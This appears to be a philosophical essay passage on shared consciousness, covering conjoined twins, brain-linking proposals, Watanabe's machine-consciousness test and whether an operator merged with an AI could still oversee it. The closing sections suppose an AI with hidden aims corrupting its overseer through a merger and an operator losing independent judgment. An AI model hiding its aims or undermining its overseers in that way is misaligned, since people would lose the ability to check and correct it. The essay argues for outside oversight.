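Divergence could happen in two ways. The signal from Krista's arm might split before it becomes conscious, so that each brain produces its own pain. Or Krista might feel the pain first, and her pain might then cause a similar one in Tatiana. The girls would describe their pain in the same words on either view. Brain scans could not settle the question either, because activity that rises and falls together in two brains might be two matching processes or one large circuit. In principle, a scientist could alter the quality of one girl's pain and see whether the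 other's had to change with it. Cochrane points out that nobody can control brain activity that finely, and that the attempt would be far too invasive.

Cochrane therefore argues for sharing indirectly:

1. The brain has no single place where everything comes together and becomes conscious.
2. Each aspect of an experience therefore occurs where the brain processes that aspect, and the brain does not normally copy it elsewhere.
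3. The brain processes important aspects of pain at stages up to and including the thalamus.
4. When Tatiana feels a pain in Krista's arm, the signal has reached her through those stages in Krista's brain.
5. So at least part of the pain is one experience that both girls have.

Aspects that the brain adds later, such as exactly where the pain is and what to do about it, could still differ between them.

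The argument depends mostly on step 2. Cochrane supports it by noting that damaging or stimulating a particular site can remove or produce a particular aspect of experience. But damage to the retina also removes sight, retinal implants such as PRIMA partly restore it, and few people think that seeing happens in the eye. A site can be an indispensable source of an experience without being where the experience occurs. Cochrane declines to say how far down into the senses consciousness extends, and the case for the thalamus depends on the answer.

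Some theories of consciousness also cast doubt on whether two people can share an experience. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that perceptions become conscious only through interactions at stages later than the thalamus, and Tim Bayne holds that the parts of an experience become conscious only as a group. Cochrane replies that whatever makes a pain conscious may lie elsewhere in the brain, or be spread across all of it, while the pain itself stays where it is. Sharing would then be possible on many theories. Cochrane accepts that it would be impossible on an extreme form of global workspace theory, in which a state's being conscious is just its being available throughout one person's brain. The twins probably draw on one source of sensation, but whether they have a single sensation depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and none has been confirmed.

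### Connecting one person's perceptions to another's decisions

The twins' brains grew together from before birth. In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein (2008) asks whether surgeons could produce something similar in two adults. He disputes the belief that conscious states are necessarily private, which some philosophers use to argue that these states cannot be physical.

Hirstein separates conscious representations from the executive processes that normally accompany them. Conscious representations are what a person perceives or remembers, such as a blue sky. Executive processes attend to those representations, check them, plan with them and stop ill-judged actions, and they also produce much of the feeling that there is a self in charge. On his account, the representations are mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, and the executive processes are mostly in the prefrontal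 lobes. In some patients with damage to one prefrontal area, perception survives but some executive process fails. These patients lie awake without speaking or responding. Those who recover say that they perceived what was around them and understood the doctors' requests, but had no impulse to act.

Bundles of millions of nerve fibres connect the temporal and prefrontal lobes. Hirstein imagines branching the bundles that leave person A's temporal lobes and running the branches to person B's prefrontal lobes, with each fibre matched to its nearest counterpart. Surgeons would also have to reproduce the links through the thalamus that help bind brain activity into one conscious state. After adjusting, B would experience A's perceptions. Hirstein insists that both people's executive processes would be working on the same representations, so B would not be getting a copy.

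B might then announce that what A calls red is actually green. That report would not be conclusive, because B's prefrontal lobes have learned over a lifetime to interpret signals from B's own temporal lobes, and A's red might look green only because the surgeons matched the fibres badly. With practice B would probably learn to call it red, and neither B nor anyone else could tell whether the experience had changed or only the label. A defender of divergence could also say that each person's executive processes complete a separate experience from shared materials, as in the twins' case.

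Hirstein himself acknowledges a limit to the procedure. B can have A's perceptions but not A's entire conscious state, which includes A's executive processes: "I cannot experience your entire conscious state without being you."

### When two minds become one

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, go past that limit. They start from patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers connecting the brain's hemispheres. In some tests these patients behave as if they had two minds, one in each hemisphere. Sotala and Valpola reason that the reverse should also be possible, and that joining two people's brains closely enough would leave one mind with access to what both people knew.

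The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola estimate that a merger would need at least millions of connections. The largest visual implant described earlier has 512 electrodes, or about one for every 400,000 fibres, using the lower fibre count. The connected brains would also have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or even years.

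Sotala and Valpola would rather avoid a complete merger, because a mind with a single focus of attention can think about only one thing at a time. They propose an exocortex instead, an artificial extension of the brain that would gradually become part of its user's thinking. It would then connect to other people's exocortices, pooling the users' knowledge while keeping several streams of thought apart. Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2013), compares this work with Hirstein's later book on the same idea. Hirstein describes two people who remain distinct while one perceives the other's states, whereas Sotala and Valpola mainly discuss two people who become one.

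The evidence from split brains is less clear than their argument requires. *Split brain* (2017) reports extensive tests of two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. They could not compare objects shown on opposite sides of their visual field, but they were fully aware that objects were present and could respond to them in ways the textbook account rules out. The researchers conclude that perception had divided but consciousness had not. If cutting 200 million fibres does not reliably divide a mind, connecting two minds with that many may not merge them. Nobody knows how many connections a merger would take, or which ones.

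### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Hirstein, Sotala and Valpola mostly discuss joining brains that everyone takes to be conscious. Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, wants to join a brain to a machine to find out whether the machine is conscious. He thinks no outside observation can settle this, so people must connect the machine to their own brains and see for themselves.

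The test relies on the fact that each hemisphere of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. It would go as follows:

1. Engineers build an artificial hemisphere from simulated nerve cells, using the wiring found in electron-microscope images of a dead person's brain. They train it on a lifetime's worth of video, and give it a virtual body if it turns out to need one.
2. Surgeons cut the three bundles of fibres that connect a volunteer's hemispheres.
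3. They insert a flat chip with electrodes on both sides, coated with living tissue so that the cut fibres grow onto it. The chip has to read from and write to every fibre needed to unite the two sides.
4. The artificial hemisphere takes over from one of the volunteer's own and receives the picture from its half of the visual field.
5. The volunteer says what they see. If both halves appear as one whole, Watanabe concludes that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness has joined the volunteer's.

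The whole procedure is theoretical. In *Rethinking our consciousness*, a 2022 Research Features interview, Watanabe says the hardware might be ready in about a decade if all goes well, but that tuning the network until it behaves like a mammal's brain will be harder.

According to OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the announcement of a talk by Watanabe, the test is valid only if an intact brain is a "master-master" system, in which each hemisphere produces its own visual consciousness rather than merely supplying data to the other. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016) offers some support. People remain conscious after surgeons detach an entire hemisphere, and when doctors briefly anaesthetise either one. So each hemisphere can sustain consciousness alone, but this doesn't show that both do so separately when they work together.

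One objection is that the volunteer's remaining hemisphere might produce the whole experience. A visual implant sends data from a camera into the brain and the user sees light, but nobody concludes that the camera is conscious. The living hemisphere might likewise receive only data from the artificial one. It could probably fill in gaps in that data, as the brain already does for the blind spot in each eye.

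Watanabe answers in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014) that the chip would imitate the natural signals between hemispheres, which he thinks do not contain everything a person consciously sees. Suppose the machine's half of the view contains a 6 in one trial and an 8 in the next, and the chip passes identical signals to the living hemisphere both times. If the volunteer sees the difference, the living hemisphere cannot have derived it from the signals, so the experience must arise in the machine.

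It is unclear how the volunteer could tell anyone what they saw. If the living hemisphere controls speech, it has to say "six" on one occasion and "eight" on another after receiving the same signals. If the machine controls the answer, an unconscious machine could give the same one. Watanabe accepts that his result would break the laws of physics as we know them, and suggests that something like it already happens in every healthy brain. He proposes that chaotic fluctuations in nerve activity, spreading through the whole system, are consciousness itself, and that they can unite the two halves of the view without carrying information in the usual sense. That is a lot to assume in order to answer the objection. Without that assumption, seeing the whole view would be some evidence that the machine was conscious, but it would not rule out the simpler explanation.

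*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that no experiment can test the view that only living tissue can be conscious, at least in its pure form, because a machine that processed information exactly as a brain does would produce the same results. In Watanabe's test, an unconscious but otherwise perfect machine hemisphere would send the right signals, and the volunteer would sincerely report a complete view. The same signals would also shape what the volunteer believed and remembered about having seen it, so the question may remain open even if Watanabe replies that volunteers see for themselves.

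A negative result would be just as hard to interpret. If half of the view stayed missing, the machine might be unconscious, or it might be conscious but badly connected. In *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik say that such tests can justify more confidence but that their results could always be overturned, which seems true of this test too.

Watanabe also describes a version for laboratory animals that could come much sooner. Researchers would cut the link between an animal's two hemispheres and replace it with an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. If the animal could match objects on its left and right with the full link, but not with the filtered one, that would support his hypothesis. But both hemispheres would be biological, so the experiment could not show that any machine was conscious.

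### An operator and a language model

An operator could share the experience of an AI agent built on a language model only if the agent had experiences. Iulia-Maria Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that science cannot currently settle whether AI can be conscious, because it has no generally accepted theory of consciousness (Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*). The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more sceptical. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism and that AI is unlikely to have it on its current path, though it becomes more plausible as AI grows more like a brain or a living thing. Watanabe's artificial hemisphere is meant to be as brain-like as possible, so passing his test would be weak evidence about whether a language model has experiences.

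An AI system might also have experiences without having one unified experience. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* points out that future systems could have several workspaces, or workspaces that only partly overlap, whereas the human brain is often thought to have one. An operator connected to one workspace might share whatever the agent experienced while reading a file but have no access to the part planning to delete it.

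The operator's brain and the model would also need a common format and common timing. Hirstein's surgeons can match each fibre to a counterpart because human brains have much the same layout, but no region of a language model stands for the left arm or the top right of the visual field. Hirstein reports that most theorists think brain areas combine their activity by oscillating in step, typically about 40 times a second. A language model produces one token after another and has no such rhythm. Engineers could build a converter that turned the model's activations into pulses at the right rate, but the operator would then receive a translation of those activations.

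Sotala and Valpola respond well to the objection about format, arguing that the cortex can learn to use almost any structured input. When surgeons rerouted nerves from young animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. People who wear a tongue display that turns images into touch feel a tickle at first, and later something like seeing. An operator might likewise learn to make sense of a model's activations.

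The reply does not show that the operator would share the machine's experience, though. Someone with a tongue display has a new visual experience produced by their own brain, not the camera's experience. The more an operator's cortex has to learn before it can interpret the model's activations, the more reason there is to think that the resulting experience is the operator's alone. An exocortex that translated between them would not help, because even if the operator came to share states with the exocortex, which might happen, they would still receive only a translation of the AI's states.

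### Whether anyone would be left to oversee the machine

If engineers overcame all of this and gave an operator the whole of an AI's conscious state, then by Hirstein's reasoning the operator would have become the AI. They would have its reasons, confidence and aims, and would experience them as their own. If the AI wrongly believed that a file was safe to delete, the operator would believe it too, and nobody inside the link could make an independent judgment.

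The model of attention that Sotala and Valpola use shows how independence could disappear well before that point. In this model, called biased competition, rival interpretations of a scene compete in each area of the cortex. Other areas add their support, and the interpretation with the most support wins. Sotala and Valpola say that an exocortex will join a mind only if it and the cortex can each tip the balance in the other. Imagine an operator joined in this way to the delivery robot that mistakes a child for a post. The numbers are invented:

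| Interpretation | Support from the operator's eyes | Support from the robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Post | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The operator, who would see a child if they were alone, would see a post when joined to the robot. They might never notice a disagreement, because the rejected interpretation need not reach awareness. The influence runs both ways, so at other times the operator's vision would correct the robot's, and the pair might make fewer mistakes overall. But when they did make a mistake, there would be no independent judgment to catch it.

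Defenders of sharing can answer that it need not go so far. The Hogan twins seem to taste the same ketchup and still disagree about it. Hirstein's procedure also gives one person another's perceptions while leaving the recipient's executive processes in place. An operator connected this way could see the child the robot had detected, notice that the robot was not slowing down, and stop it. This is the strongest argument for sharing, and it applies to machines that perceive well but act badly.

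It does not cover machines that perceive badly. Hirstein describes how much the brain edits perceptions before executive processes receive them, for example by filling gaps, evening out colours and sharpening the edges of objects. A machine's finished representation would also be edited, and if the robot had already merged the child with the post, the operator would perceive only a post. In the version of the operation where surgeons also cut B's executive processes off from B's own perceptions, the operator would have nothing to compare it with. An operator who took in a machine's perceptions might also acquire its preferences. Sotala's review suggests that some of what people value lies in this early processing, which marks certain things as attractive before people have thought about them.

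A bolder answer is that merging with an AI would be the best way to check its goals. Sotala and Valpola suggest that two minds might merge to prove to each other that they are committed to the same aim, and that neither could betray the other afterward. This would be very valuable when nobody can fully trust an AI's account of itself. But the merged mind would have the preferences of both. By the time the operator could examine the AI's goals from the inside, they would partly be the operator's own, so the operator could no longer judge them impartially. Sotala and Valpola also warn that someone could build a deliberately flawed mind to merge with an enemy's. An AI with hidden aims could do the same to its overseer.

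The operator might instead merge briefly, look around, separate and then decide. Sotala and Valpola think that cutting the connections might restore two minds much like the original ones, but leave open whether separation after some point would do serious damage. The operator would also remember having agreed with the machine. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind is bound by contracts one of its members signed. An employer would also have to decide whether the person who emerged still had the job and authority to stop the machine.

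Finally, a merged mind would still need someone outside it to watch it, using records, tests and a stop control. It might restrain its artificial part in the way that people's executive processes interrupt habits and hold back impulses. But societies do not rely on self-restraint alone even for judges and surgeons, and they would have less reason to do so for a wholly new kind of mind. The outside overseer would have more reason to hesitate than the overseer of an ordinary AI, because switching the system off might injure the person who had joined it.
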